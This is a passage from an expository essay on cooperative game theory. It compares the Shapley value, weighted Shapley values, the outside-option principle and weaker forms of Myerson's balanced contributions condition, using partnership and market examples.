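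In the market with four buyers, the Shapley value corresponds to a price of 4/5. Wiese takes an equal split as the norm, so the seller's power is worth 4/5 − 1/2 = 3/10 to her. The buyer who gets the item loses the same amount relative to this norm. (Wiese gives the loss as 9/20 because he compares 1/2 with what a buyer expects before anyone knows who will get the item.) Someone who takes the core's price of 1 as the norm would say that the seller gets 1/5 too little. If we instead ask "Where would you be without me?", we don't need a norm, but we find no imbalance. Wiese suggests taking the equal losses as given and looking for the imbalance in what people do to bring them about, such as paying a high price, but whether that price is unfair is still a matter of judgement.

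Wiese admits that payoffs other than the Shapley value may give a less clear result, but they can also make his measure assign power to the wrong player. If bidding gives the seller the whole gain when there are two buyers but only half when there is one, she loses more if a buyer withdraws than that buyer loses if she does. By Wiese's definition, each buyer would have power over her, although she has taken the whole gain. The definition measures what each player has at stake in a deal already made, and a player who has done well out of the deal has more at stake. Equal losses are therefore weak evidence of who was in the stronger position when the players agreed on the price.

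### An alternative that nobody would take

In the partnership game, an argument about bargaining strength leads to the opposite complaint, that the senior partner gets too much when impacts are equal. With one junior she gets 110, which includes the 80 she can earn alone, but she may not be able to use this 80 in negotiations.

Suppose neither partner earns anything until they agree, both are equally patient, and either can leave at any time. If nobody could leave, they would split the 160 equally. The senior would earn 80 by leaving, the same as the equal split gives her, so the junior can ignore her threat to leave. Each gets 80, and he receives the whole surplus. This follows the outside-option principle, which says that an alternative affects the deal only if it is better than what the player would get without it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, derive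 the principle from a model of bargaining and report an experiment in which it predicted well.

The difference is clearest when the senior's stand-alone worth changes and the joint worth stays at 160. If she could earn 60 alone, she would get 100 under equal impacts and still get 80 under the outside-option principle. If she could earn 100 alone, she would get 120 under equal impacts and 100 under the principle. Under equal impacts, her share rises by half of any improvement in her alternative. Under the principle, it stays at 80 until her alternative exceeds 80, then rises one-for-one.

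The model behind the principle is the economist Ariel Rubinstein's game of alternating offers. One player proposes a division, the other accepts or makes a counter-offer, and every round of delay makes the total less valuable. If a payoff in the next round is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff now, the player who makes the first offer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the total, which approaches half as δ approaches 1. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) covers the case where a player who has just refused an offer may also leave for good. This option changes the division only if one player's alternative would give them more than this deal, in which case that player gets the value of the alternative and the other gets the rest.

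Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure leads to 110 and 50 because the talks end by chance rather than by a player's choice. Osborne (2018) explains the difference in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides. If chance may end the talks after any refusal, a player who refuses an offer may end up with the stand-alone worth. A higher stand-alone worth therefore makes refusing less risky, even for a player who would never choose to leave. If leaving is optional, a player leaves only when that is better than staying, so a poor option has no effect. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, had already separated the two reasons for reaching agreement, impatience and the risk of a breakdown.

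Which model fits the partners depends on what happens while they negotiate:

- They have closed the office until they agree, and either can leave for good. Each gets 80.
- A competitor or a client could put an end to the partnership before they agree, and each would then work alone. The senior gets 110 and the junior gets 50.
- They run separate practices while they discuss a merger, and each year of talks earns them 80 and 20. Delay costs them only the surplus, so they again get 110 and 50.

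Binmore and colleagues likewise advise that wage bargaining during a strike should start from what each side receives while the strike lasts. The worths are 80, 20 and 160 in all three cases, so a transferable-utility game does not contain the information needed to tell them apart. Balanced contributions gives 110 and 50 in each.

The outside-option principle depends on when players may leave. If a player can leave just after the other has refused her offer, she can present the offer as final, and he believes her in some equilibria but not in others. The principle also gives no clear answer for the whole firm. Binmore and colleagues describe a three-player game of alternating offers, due to Avner Shaked, in which any division can be an equilibrium outcome if a payoff in the next round is worth at least half as much as the same payoff now. They also say that their theory has little bearing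 on what a just agreement would be. The principle therefore weakens the defence of equal impacts as a balance of threats, but it doesn't refute the view that it is fair to credit the senior with the 80 she could earn alone.

### What a rival buyer is worth

In the market game, a seller who doesn't sell to one buyer can sell to the other. Suppose buyer 2 values the item at 1 and buyer 3 values it at a smaller amount, l. The Shapley value gives 1/2 + l/6 to the seller, 1/2 − l/3 to buyer 2, and l/6 to buyer 3, even though the total benefit is greatest when buyer 2 gets the item. In the core, the seller gets at least l and buyer 3 gets nothing. The outside-option principle gives the seller 1/2 or l, whichever is larger.

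| Buyer 3's benefit from the item | Seller's Shapley payoff | Seller's payoff under the outside-option principle | Seller's payoff in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

Compared with the principle, the Shapley value gives the seller too much when the rival buyer is weak and too little when the rival is strong. A rival who would pay at most 0.4 puts no pressure on a buyer already paying 0.5, but one who would pay 0.8 puts a lot of pressure on him.

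The principle still depends on an assumption about how the seller treats the buyers. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a game in which the seller chooses one buyer to bargain with in each round, and a coin toss decides who names a price. If nobody's behaviour depends on earlier rounds, the price approaches the principle's prediction as the loss from delay shrinks. If behaviour can depend on the past, a much wider range of prices is possible. With two identical buyers, the seller may get as little as half the surplus.

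These low prices arise when everyone expects her to return to the same buyer after a failed round. The other buyer then hardly competes, and the buyer she is talking to has no reason to raise his offer. Abreu and Manea rule out these prices by assuming that a buyer's chance of getting the item doesn't rise sharply after his talks with the seller fail. They rule out very high prices by assuming that she never approaches a buyer hoping the talks will fail. Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1990 that she gets everything in every equilibrium if the two buyers are identical and chance chooses the buyer in each round. Her strong position therefore gets her the whole gain only if she would really turn to the other buyer. Her Shapley payoff of 2/3 lies between the two extremes, but nothing in these models singles it out.

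### Roth's third player

Alvin Roth's example is a harder case for equal impacts, because two of its three players prefer pairing with each other to pairing with the third. Players 1 and 2 can get 1/2 each together, but either would get at most 1/4 with player 3, who would get 3/4 and could not share it. Roth therefore expects payoffs of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, while Myerson's rule gives 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. The rule's payoffs equal the expected payoffs of a lottery in which players 1 and 2 pair up with probability 7/9, and each of them pairs up with player 3 with probability 1/9. It is hard to see why players 1 and 2 would agree to this lottery when they can have their best outcome for certain.

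Myerson's answer depends on what happens if only one of them, say player 2, stops talking to player 3 while player 1 keeps talking to both. Under his rule, if any two players stop talking to each other, both must lose the same amount.

- Without the talks between players 1 and 3, player 1 would get 1/2 and player 3 would get 0. Player 3 must therefore get 1/2 less than player 1.
- Without the talks between players 1 and 2, player 1 would get 1/4 and player 2 would get 0. Player 2 must therefore get 1/4 less than player 1.

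If the players could divide a total of 1 freely, these gaps would give them 7/12, 1/3 and 1/12. But player 1 can never get more than 1/2, so the payoffs are 1/2, 1/4 and 0. If player 2 alone breaks with player 3, his payoff falls from 5/12 to 1/4 rather than 1/3. The next table gives the payoffs of players 1 and 2 for each combination of choices.

| | Player 2 talks to player 3 | Player 2 does not |
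|---|---|---|
| Player 1 talks to player 3 | 5/12 and 5/12 | 1/2 and 1/4 |
| Player 1 does not | 1/4 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Myerson concludes that players 1 and 2 will both keep talking to player 3 if they decide separately. Talking is indeed never worse for either, whatever the other does. But if both have stopped, neither gains by starting again, since each gets 1/2 either way. Both refusing to talk to player 3 is therefore also an equilibrium, and both prefer it. They could reach it by promising each other to ignore player 3. Myerson's paper describes conferences as places where players sign binding agreements, so it is hard to explain why players 1 and 2 could not sign this one. Roth's expectation seems the better prediction here.

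Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, used his example to criticise two existing ways of extending the Shapley value to games without transferable utility, one by Harsanyi and one by Shapley, rather than Myerson's paper. Shapley's version, the λ-transfer value, treats utility as if players could exchange it at fixed rates. At equal rates, every pair in Roth's game is worth 1, as is the group of three, so each player gets 1/3, even though the other two have no use for player 3. Myerson's rule produces Harsanyi's solution in this game.

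Harsanyi's reply, *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"* (1980), argued that cooperative solutions in general often run into such difficulties, and that the best way to avoid them is to model the bargaining itself. The drawback, as in the models of walkouts, is that the results change with the rules about who can leave and when.

Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, was more optimistic about Harsanyi's solution and reported that the difficulties "disappear" under it. Roth's example is the p = 1/4 case of a family in which player 3's partner gets p, for any p below 1/2. Harsanyi's solution, calculated as above, gives player 3 a payoff of 2p/3, which approaches zero as he has less to offer, while the λ-transfer value gives him 1/3 however small p is. Harsanyi's solution is an improvement, but it still gives player 3 something for every positive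 p, even though players 1 and 2 never need him.

The example is a weaker objection to balanced contributions when players can transfer money. Player 3 could then offer player 1 more than 1/2 of the total of 1 that they earn together, so players 1 and 2 could no longer be sure that the other would stay in their partnership.

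## Unequal weights

A simple way to let one player gain more than another from their cooperation is to keep Myerson's condition and attach a weight to each player. Every player i has a fixed positive number w_i, and the impacts must be proportional to these numbers:

$$\frac{f_i(N)-f_i(N\setminus j)}{w_i}=\frac{f_j(N)-f_j(N\setminus i)}{w_j}.$$

If the senior partner has a weight of 3 and each junior has a weight of 1, the senior must lose three times as much when a junior leaves as that junior loses when she leaves. Together with efficiency, this condition yields the weighted Shapley value, which Shapley introduced in his doctoral thesis in 1953. It divides every Harsanyi dividend in proportion to the members' weights. Writing w(S) for the total weight of group S,

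$$f_i(N)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{w_i}{w(S)}\,\Delta(S).$$

The senior gets 45 of each dividend of 60, so she earns 80 + 45 + 45 = 170, and each junior earns 20 + 15 = 35. If a junior leaves, the senior's payoff falls by 45, to 125. If the senior leaves, each junior's payoff falls by 15, to 20.

The proof hardly changes. When j leaves, i loses the share w_i/w(S) of every dividend from a group that contains them both. Dividing that loss by w_i leaves the sum of Δ(S)/w(S) over those groups, which is the same for both players. For uniqueness, the impact of i on j is now w_j/w_i times the impact of j on i, and collecting terms as before gives

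$$w(N)\,f_i(N)=w_i\,[v(N)-v(N\setminus i)]+\sum_{j\neq i}w_j\,f_i(N\setminus j).$$

For the senior, 5f₁ = 3 × 200 + 125 + 125 = 850, so she gets 170. Béal and colleagues credit the result to Mas-Colell and Hart, who also extended the potential to weights. As Hart presents it, a player's payoff is w_i times the increase in the weighted potential when the player joins.

Myerson already had the weighted condition in 1980, with multipliers λ_i equal to 1/w_i, but he used the multipliers to compare one person's utility with another's. To connect his rule with Harsanyi's solution, he also required the payoffs to maximise the sum of all payoffs, each multiplied by its λ. With transferable utility, this sum has a maximum only if every λ is equal, because otherwise moving money to a player with a larger λ would raise it without limit. Unequal weights therefore need some other meaning in games with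 transferable utility.

Fixed weights have one clear advantage over the proportional rules, which take their weights from stand-alone worths. With fixed weights, counting the rent from the partners' flats does not change how the partners divide a surplus, and the rule satisfies additivity. However, it violates symmetry, because two juniors who add the same amount to every group can earn different amounts.

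### Weights as bargaining ability

Shapley gave "differences in bargaining ability" as an example of a reason for weights, in a passage of his thesis quoted by Haeringer (1998) in *A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value*. Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure seems to support this. If each player's chance of proposing is proportional to a fixed weight, the same derivation leads to the weighted recursion. The senior with a weight of 3 would propose three times out of five in the whole firm, and three times out of four with a single junior. In the partnership game, a higher weight always brings higher pay.

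In the market game it does not. Suppose the seller and buyer 3 each keep a weight of 1 and buyer 2's weight rises:

| Buyer 2's weight | Seller | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| √2 (about 1.41) | 0.621 | 0.172 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.333 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.490 |

At a weight of 4, the exact payoffs are 8/15, 2/15 and 1/3. Buyer 2 gets 2/15, less than the 1/6 he got when all weights were equal, while his rival's payoff has doubled to 1/3.

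The cause is the negative dividend. Raising buyer 2's weight from 1 to 4 raises his share of the gain with the seller from 1/2 to 4/5. It also raises his share of the dividend of −1 that belongs to all three players, from 1/3 to 2/3. He gains 0.30 and loses 0.33. For any weight w, his payoff is

$$\frac{w}{w+1}-\frac{w}{w+2}=\frac{w}{(w+1)(w+2)},$$

which peaks at w = √2 and then falls towards zero. The weighted condition itself leads to the same place, because it applies to harm as well as to gain. The two buyers are rivals, so if buyer 2 has four times the weight, buyer 3's presence must cost him four times as much as his own presence costs buyer 3. The amounts are 2/3 and 1/6.

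Proposing more often does not help buyer 2 in the bargaining procedure. He adds nothing to a group that already contains the seller and buyer 3, so he gains only if buyer 3 makes a failed proposal and drops out. His payoff is the chance that buyer 3 is the proposer, multiplied by what he would get from the seller with buyer 3 gone. This is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 with equal weights, and 1/6 × 4/5 = 2/15 if his weight is 4. The extra weight would help him against the seller alone, but it also makes buyer 3 propose less often.

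The seller's payoff also falls, from 2/3 to 8/15, although buyer 3 is no tougher than before and she could sell to him. This counts against defending the result on the grounds that a buyer known to bargain hard drives the seller to his rival.

Guillermo Owen discovered the problem in 1968 and suggested, in *A Note on the Shapley Value*, reading the weights as "coefficients of slowness to reach decision". Kalai and Samet's *On Weighted Shapley Values* (1987) showed that the weighted value is still an average of marginal contributions over orders of arrival, but the orders are no longer equally likely. Each order is filled from the back, and each remaining player's chance of taking the last free place is proportional to their weight, so players with larger weights tend to arrive later.

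Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, describes an equivalent lottery for whole-number weights. A hat holds one ticket for the seller, one for buyer 3 and four for buyer 2. The tickets are drawn one by one, and each player arrives when their last ticket comes out. Buyer 2 arrives last two-thirds of the time, and in those cases he adds nothing.

A player gains by arriving late when marginal contributions grow with the size of the group, as they do in the partnership game. Dov Monderer, Dov Samet and Shapley proved in 1992 that convex games are the only ones in which a higher weight never lowers a player's payoff. Dehez calls Owen's finding "an embarrassing fact" for anyone who reads weights as bargaining ability.

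### Reversing the weights for losses

Haeringer tried to restore that reading. He reasoned that a strong bargainer should take the largest share of a gain and the smallest share of a loss. His rule divides positive dividends in proportion to the weights w, and negative dividends in proportion to 1/w. If buyer 2 has a weight of 4, he bears only 1/9 of the dividend of −1, and the seller and buyer 3 bear 4/9 each. The seller gets 0.26, buyer 2 gets 0.69 and buyer 3 gets 0.06. Under this rule, a higher weight never lowers a player's payoff.

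The repair has a price:

- Additivity holds only for pairs of games in which every group's dividend has the same sign. Haeringer defends this on the ground that adding a game where a group helps to one where it hurts hides what the group does in each.
- The weighted condition fails. With buyer 2 present, the seller gets 0.24 less than the 1/2 she would share with buyer 3 alone, while buyer 2 gets 0.69 more because of her. The two impacts don't even have the same sign, which is all that a weaker condition due to André Casajus requires.
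- Players can end up paying to take part.

Haeringer gives an example of the last problem. Three players each earn nothing alone, players 1 and 2 earn 12 together, either of them earns 6 with player 3, and all three earn 12. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, his rule pays them −1.05, 7.13 and 5.92, so player 1 would do better alone. The same can happen in the market game. If both buyers have a weight of 4 and the seller has a weight of 1, her payoff is 0.4 − 0.667, or about −0.27, so she would have to pay the buyers to take the item. An ordinary weighted Shapley value never gives anyone a negative payoff in a game where adding a member never lowers a group's worth.

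Haeringer also treats a negative dividend as a loss over which people bargain, but nobody loses anything in the market game. The dividend of −1 corrects for the other two dividends counting a single sale twice, and it is hard to see why a skilled negotiator should be better at avoiding that correction.

### Size, productivity and priority

Some players represent groups of people. Kalai and Samet mention parties, cities and management boards, and they prove that group size is the right weight when a player can act only if everyone in its group takes part. If the individuals are then treated as the players and receive their ordinary Shapley values, each group's total equals its player's weighted Shapley value in the original game, with group sizes as weights.

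For example, suppose buyer 2 is a family of four who must all sign the contract. Together they get 2/15, the same as a single buyer with a weight of 4. This also explains the slowness Owen describes, because the family can't buy anything until its last member has arrived.

Kalai and Samet's other special case is a group in which any one member can act for all. The group's total is the weighted value of the dual game, which measures what a group can prevent. If any of the four relatives can buy the item, the market has five buyers, and each gets 1/30. The family again gets 2/15, but the seller gets 5/6 instead of 8/15. In both cases the family earns less than a single buyer would. Buyer 3 gains when all four relatives must sign, and the seller gains when any one of them can. A group that decides by majority fits neither case.

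*Fair Economic Division*, a 2024 technical report from the University of Texas at El Paso, makes a similar argument by counting a worker with twice the productivity as two workers. In its example, three people write a program and sell it for $1 million, and the program would be worthless if any one of them were missing. The first is twice as productive as each of the others. Under the Shapley value, each gets a third. If two ordinary workers replace the first person, there are four equal players who get $250,000 each, so the first person should get $500,000.

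In a second example, persons 1 and 2 make a program with person 3 and a related one with person 4. Each program sells for $1 million alone, and the two sell for $2.5 million together. Counting person 1 twice gives persons 1 to 4 $1.2, $0.6, $0.35 and $0.35 million, compared with about $0.79, $0.79, $0.46 and $0.46 million under equal weights. The formula, which the report presents as new, is the weighted Shapley value with productivities as weights.

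The replacement is convincing for the first program because everyone is needed. The report imposes it only in such games, and additivity then extends the formula to all others. This assumes that the two workers who replace a productive one are useless unless both are present. Real programmers who each do half the work would usually produce something separately. The formula can also lower the pay of a more productive worker. If a firm has one vacancy and two applicants, with the same worths as in the market game, rating one applicant as four times as productive would cut that applicant's pay from 1/6 to 2/15.

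The worths also usually reflect productivity already. Casajus (2022), in *Shapley values non negatively weighted TU games*, notes that the weights in a weighted Shapley value don't affect what groups can earn, and interprets them as reflecting things like bargaining skills or responsibilities. The senior partner earns 80 alone because she is more productive, so giving her a higher weight as well would count her productivity twice. The program is different because its worths don't show who did more.

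If the complaint is that the first person did more work, though, a simpler remedy than unequal weights is to treat the work as a cost. If it cost the first person $200,000 and the others $100,000 each, reimbursing all three and splitting the remaining $600,000 equally would pay them $400,000, $300,000 and $300,000.

Weights can also express priority. A player with a weight of zero gets nothing from a dividend shared with someone whose weight is positive. But if two players both have a weight of zero, the formula does not determine how they divide a dividend that only they share. Kalai and Samet solve this by ranking the players in levels. A group's dividend then goes only to its members on the highest level, in proportion to their weights. The division under any such ranking is the limit of divisions under positive weights, as the weights of lower levels shrink toward zero relative to those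 of higher levels.

If the senior has priority over both juniors, she takes the whole surplus, so she gets 200 and each junior gets 20. If the juniors have priority over her, each partner gets 80. *A characterization of the family of Weighted priority values* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2022) also allows a priority order that leaves some players unranked relative to each other. If the senior has priority over junior 2, her trainee, but not over junior 3, she gets 80 + 60 + 30 = 170, the trainee gets 20, and junior 3 gets 50.

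"Priority" is an odd word for the rule's effect in the market game. If buyer 2 has priority over the other two players, he takes the whole gain of 1 from trading with the seller but also bears the whole dividend of −1, so he gets nothing. The seller and buyer 3 get 1/2 each.

### Fitting weights to any division

None of these readings comes from the axioms. Kalai and Samet characterise the weighted values by efficiency, additivity, Shapley's null-player axiom and two other conditions. The first is that nobody gets a negative payoff if adding members never lowers a group's worth. The second applies to partners who are powerless unless all of them are present, such as people who each own part of one patent. They must divide their total payoff as they would if they were bargaining over that sum alone. Kalai and Samet point out that anyone who accepts these axioms must use a weighted Shapley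 value, but the axioms don't determine the weights.

This matters because weighted Shapley values can produce a wide range of divisions. Monderer, Samet and Shapley proved that every division in the core of a game is a weighted Shapley value for some weights, if players can also be assigned priority levels. In a convex game the converse also holds, so the core and the set of weighted values are the same. Dehez quotes their remark that this is "somewhat surprising", since the core and the weighted values come from such different ideas.

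In the partnership game, the core consists of all divisions of the 240 that pay each junior between 20 and 80. Suppose the firm pays salaries of 75 to junior 2 and 25 to junior 3, although they are equally useful to it, and the senior gets the remaining 140. Weights of 11 for the senior, 121 for junior 2 and 1 for junior 3 produce exactly this division. Unless someone can measure the weights independently, the weighted condition therefore rules out only divisions that would give somebody a reason to leave.

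The condition does have consequences across games. If the weights of 121 and 1 are real, junior 2 should take more than 99% of any surplus the two juniors make on their own project, and one could check whether he does. The condition also requires the weights to be consistent among any three players. If the senior splits surpluses equally with junior 2 and three to one in his own favor with junior 3, then junior 2 must get three times as much as junior 3 when those two work together. Bargaining ability need not be consistent in this way, because a junior who gives way to the senior out of respect may be stubborn with the other junior.

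Fixing the weights gives the condition this content, but it also means that they don't respond when a player's situation changes. Béal and colleagues illustrated this with farmers who trade land. The weights also can't adjust to a change in bargaining position. When a seller faces two buyers, bidding gives her the whole gain, and a weighted value can reproduce this only by giving her priority over at least one of them. If the other buyer leaves, an equal split seems reasonable because she has nobody else to sell to. But she keeps her priority over the remaining buyer, so the weighted value still gives her everything.

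## Weaker versions of the condition

Weights replace Myerson's equality with another exact requirement, but weaker requirements are also possible. In their survey of similar axioms, *Necessary versus equal players in axiomatic studies*, Béal and Navarro (2020) distinguish two ways of weakening a demand for equal treatment. An axiom can require only that two amounts have the same sign, or it can require equality for fewer players. Economists have applied both to balanced contributions, and have also tried requiring equality only in total or on average. In all these versions, a player who leaves is removed from the game, and the worths of the groups without that player stay the same.

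### Matching signs

The mildest demand is that two players affect each other in the same direction. If j's presence raises i's payoff, i's presence must raise j's. If one lowers the other's payoff or leaves it unchanged, the same must hold in reverse:

$$\operatorname{sign}\bigl[f_i(N)-f_i(N\setminus j)\bigr]=\operatorname{sign}\bigl[f_j(N)-f_j(N\setminus i)\bigr].$$

Equal division fails even this test, because a junior has no impact on the senior, while the senior has an impact of 60 on the junior. The bidding outcome in the market game, where the seller gets everything when there are two buyers but only half when there is one, also fails.

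Casajus (2020), in *Weakly balanced contributions and the weighted Shapley values*, combined the sign condition with efficiency and marginality, Young's requirement that a player's payoff depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. The solutions that satisfy all three are exactly the weighted Shapley values with positive weights.

A condition on signs leads to exact proportions because it applies to every game. Suppose a rule splits a pair's dividend equally but gives the seller 40% and each buyer 30% of a dividend that all three generate. In the market game, the seller gains 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 from buyer 2's presence and buyer 2 gains 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 from the seller's, so the signs match. If the buyers instead get in each other's way and all three together earn only 0.5, the dividend of the three is −1.5. The seller's gain becomes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and buyer 2's becomes 0.5 − 0.45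 = 0.05, so the signs differ. Whenever two players share different dividends in different ratios, some negative dividend will make one lose and the other gain. Only fixed ratios, which means fixed weights, avoid this.

Casajus gives two ways back to the Shapley value. One is to restore full balanced contributions. The other is to replace the sign condition with symmetry, which is Young's theorem. Symmetry says only that interchangeable players get the same, so it seems to have nothing to say about a senior and a junior. With marginality, it settles their case:

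- The junior adds 20 to nobody and 160 − 80 = 80 to the senior.
- If the senior earned only 20 alone and the two earned 100 together, he would still add 20 and 80. The two would then be interchangeable, and each would get 50.
- By marginality he must get 50 in the actual firm as well, which leaves her 110.

Anyone who raises the productivity objection therefore has to reject marginality. Under the proportional split, the junior's pay falls from 50 to 32 as the senior's stand-alone worth rises from 20 to 80, although the junior adds as much to the firm as before. The case for the equal split depends largely on whether that fall is unfair.

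Symmetry can also be weakened. Casajus (2018), in *Symmetry, mutual dependence, and the weighted Shapley values*, separates players who are equally productive, like the two juniors, from players who are productive only jointly, like the seller and a lone buyer. Weighted values can give equally productive players payoffs of opposite sign, but they never do this to players who are productive only jointly. Suppose two juniors earn 20 each alone but only 10 together, because they compete for the same clients. With weights of 3 and 1, the first gets 20 − 22.5 = −2.5 and the second gets 12.5. Béal and Navarro showed that one of Casajus's characterisations of the weighted values requires matching signs only for necessary players, those without whom every group earns nothing. Li, Xu and van den Brink (2024), in *Sign properties and axiomatizations of the weighted division values*, relaxed symmetry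 in a similar way in an axiomatisation of equal division, which also left the weights free.

### Equality only between equal contributors

Yokote, Kongo and Funaki (2018), in *The balanced contributions property for equal contributors*, kept Myerson's exact equality but applied it only to two players who add the same amount to the whole group, that is, when v(N∖i) = v(N∖j). In the partnership game this covers the two juniors, who add 80 each, but not the disputed pairing of a junior with the senior, who adds 200. In the market game it covers the two buyers, who add nothing, but not the disputed pairing of a buyer with the seller.

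This weaker condition is used together with efficiency and weak covariance. Weak covariance requires that if all worths double, payoffs double, and that if every player adds the same fixed sum to the worth of every group they join, every payoff rises by that sum. The values that satisfy all three conditions are the r-egalitarian Shapley values. One way to calculate them is to multiply the worth of every group smaller than the whole by a number r that depends only on the group's size, and then take the Shapley value.

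If every r is 1, this is the Shapley value, and if every r is 0, it is equal division. If every r is the same number between 0 and 1, it is an egalitarian Shapley value, a mixture of the two. Ju, van den Brink and Funaki (2013), in *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism*, treat this mixture as a compromise between rewarding marginal contributions and giving everyone the same amount. The discounted Shapley values, which also belong here, shrink a subgroup's worth by a constant factor for each missing member, for a group of given size.

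With r = 1/2, the partners get 110, 65 and 65. If a junior leaves, the senior gets 95 and the other junior still gets 65. If the senior leaves, the juniors get 20 each. The juniors' impact on each other is zero both ways, as the condition requires. A junior now adds 15 to the senior's payoff, while the senior adds 45 to each junior's.

These values allow more equal pay than the Shapley value gives, but leave little room for less equal pay. They are little use to someone who thinks the Shapley value underpays the senior, because any r between 0 and 1 pays her even less. The axioms allow r to exceed 1, and r = 1.6 for single players would reproduce the proportional split of 128 and 32. But the same r must apply to every pair. If one person earned 100 alone, another earned nothing alone, and they earned 100 together, r = 1.6 would give the first 130 and leave the second owing 30.

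### Equality around a cycle

Kamijo and Kongo (2009), in *Axiomatizations of the Values for TU Games Using the Balanced Cycle Contributions*, thought it unrealistic to expect balance between every two people in a large society, so they proposed that it hold only overall. The excess claim of i against j is i's impact on j minus j's impact on i. Balanced contributions requires every excess claim to be zero. Balanced cycle contributions requires only that, however the players are arranged in a circle, the excess claims of each player against the next add up to zero. Kamijo and Kongo liken this to a market, where individual excess demands cancel out in equilibrium.

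With three players, the payoffs in the whole game appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

$$f_1(N\setminus 3)+f_2(N\setminus 1)+f_3(N\setminus 2)=f_1(N\setminus 2)+f_2(N\setminus 3)+f_3(N\setminus 1).$$

Circles of three are enough, since any longer circle breaks up into triangles. For two players the condition is empty.

The cycle condition directly restricts only the payoffs in the games with one player fewer, not how the whole group divides its total. Myerson's condition fixes the gap between every two players' payoffs in the whole game, and these gaps have to be consistent among any three players. The cycle condition requires the same consistency but doesn't require the payoffs in the whole game to have those gaps.

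Many more rules pass as a result. Kamijo and Kongo list equal division, the equal allocation of non-separable costs (described below), and the rule that gives each player their stand-alone worth plus an equal share of the remainder. Neither example game can be used to distinguish between rules here, because both contain two identical players, and any rule that treats those two alike passes. For example, even the bidding outcome passes in the market game.

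The test can rule out some rules when all three players differ. Suppose junior 3 could earn 40 alone instead of 20, and every group he belongs to earns 20 more, so the surpluses are unchanged. Under the Shapley value, the left side is 110 + 20 + 70 and the right side is 110 + 50 + 40, both 200. Under the proportional split, the left side is 128 + 20 + 60 = 208 and the right side is 120 + 32 + 40 = 192. The proportional rules therefore fail, even though the condition places no requirement on any single pair.

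To get back to the Shapley value, Kamijo and Kongo add efficiency and the null player out property, under which nobody's payoff changes when a player who adds nothing leaves. The proof invents such a player. Let the senior and junior 2 take on a silent partner k who adds nothing to any group. The cycle condition for the three of them reads

$$f_1(12)+f_2(2k)+f_k(1k)=f_1(1k)+f_2(12)+f_k(2k).$$

The silent partner gets nothing and changes nobody's pay, so this becomes f₁ + 20 = 80 + f₂. The senior must get 60 more than the junior, so of the 160 the senior gets 110 and the junior 50. The same step works for any two players in any game and turns the cycle condition into Myerson's.

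A different kind of newcomer leads to a different rule. Suppose the two partners take on an associate who adds to every group that group's average income per member. He raises the senior's 80 to 160, the junior's 20 to 40, and the pair's 160 to 240. If his departure must leave everyone else's pay unchanged, the senior and the associate get 80 each without the junior, and the junior and the associate get 20 each without the senior. The cycle condition then becomes f₁ + 20 + 80 = 80 + f₂ + 20, so the partners get 80 each. Kamijo and Kongo prove that the cycle condition and this requirement about departures together lead to equal division in every game. The cycle condition is compatible with both rules, and the choice between them depends on which kind of newcomer should have no effect on the others' pay.

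Kongo (2018), in *Balanced contributions based on indirect claims and the Shapley value*, found a condition weaker than Myerson's but stronger than the cycle version. It needs only a weaker form of the null player out property to give the Shapley value.

The cycle condition has been useful where exact balance between pairs is impossible. Funaki, Koriyama and Nakada (2026), in *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles*, study players who belong to separate units. Suppose each office of the firm divides its own income by the Shapley value, and the partners split equally whatever the firm earns beyond the offices' total. In a single office, the senior and juniors 2 and 3 get 140, 50 and 50. If junior 3 moves to an office of his own, the offices earn 160 and 20, 60 is left over, and the partners get 130, 70 and 40. If the senior moves out instead, they get 120, 60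 and 60. Junior 3's move lowers the senior's payoff by 10, while the senior's move raises his by 10, so Myerson's equality, with moving out in place of leaving, fails for this pair. Funaki and colleagues instead use a form of the cycle condition. Because it doesn't restrict payoffs in an office of two, they too add a player who contributes nothing to determine the payoffs.

### Equal average impact

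Béal, Deschamps and Solal (2014), in *Balanced collective contributions, the equal allocation of non-separable costs*, consider the average change in the remaining players' payoffs when one player leaves. They require this average to be the same whoever leaves. The condition is a variant of Myerson's and does not follow from it. The Shapley value violates it here. The senior's departure lowers the others' payoffs by 30 each, but a junior's departure lowers them by only 15 on average, because the other junior loses nothing.

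With efficiency, the condition allows only one rule. If i leaves, the others' payoffs fall in total by v(N) − v(N∖i) − f_i(N). This total must be the same for every player, so each player's payoff equals their marginal contribution to the whole group minus a common amount. Accountants call this the equal allocation of non-separable costs:

$$f_i(N)=v(N)-v(N\setminus i)+\frac1n\Bigl[v(N)-\sum_{j\in N}\bigl(v(N)-v(N\setminus j)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

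The Tennessee Valley Authority, the American public agency that built dams along the Tennessee River, applied it in the 1930s to share their costs.

In the partnership game, the marginal contributions are 200, 80 and 80, which add up to 120 more than the 240 available. Each partner gives up 40, so the senior gets 160 and each junior gets 40. With only one junior, the senior gets 110 and the junior gets 50. If the senior leaves, each junior loses 20. If a junior leaves, the senior loses 50 and the other junior gains 10, an average loss of 20. The average losses match, even though the senior loses 50 when a junior leaves and a junior loses only 20 when the senior leaves.

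In the market game the rule gives the seller 1 with two buyers and 1/2 with one. The Shapley value does not produce this bidding outcome, which here follows from an axiom that still requires a form of equality. If the seller leaves, the buyers lose nothing, so the average effect on them is zero. If buyer 3 leaves, the seller loses 1/2 and buyer 2 gains 1/2, so the average is again zero.

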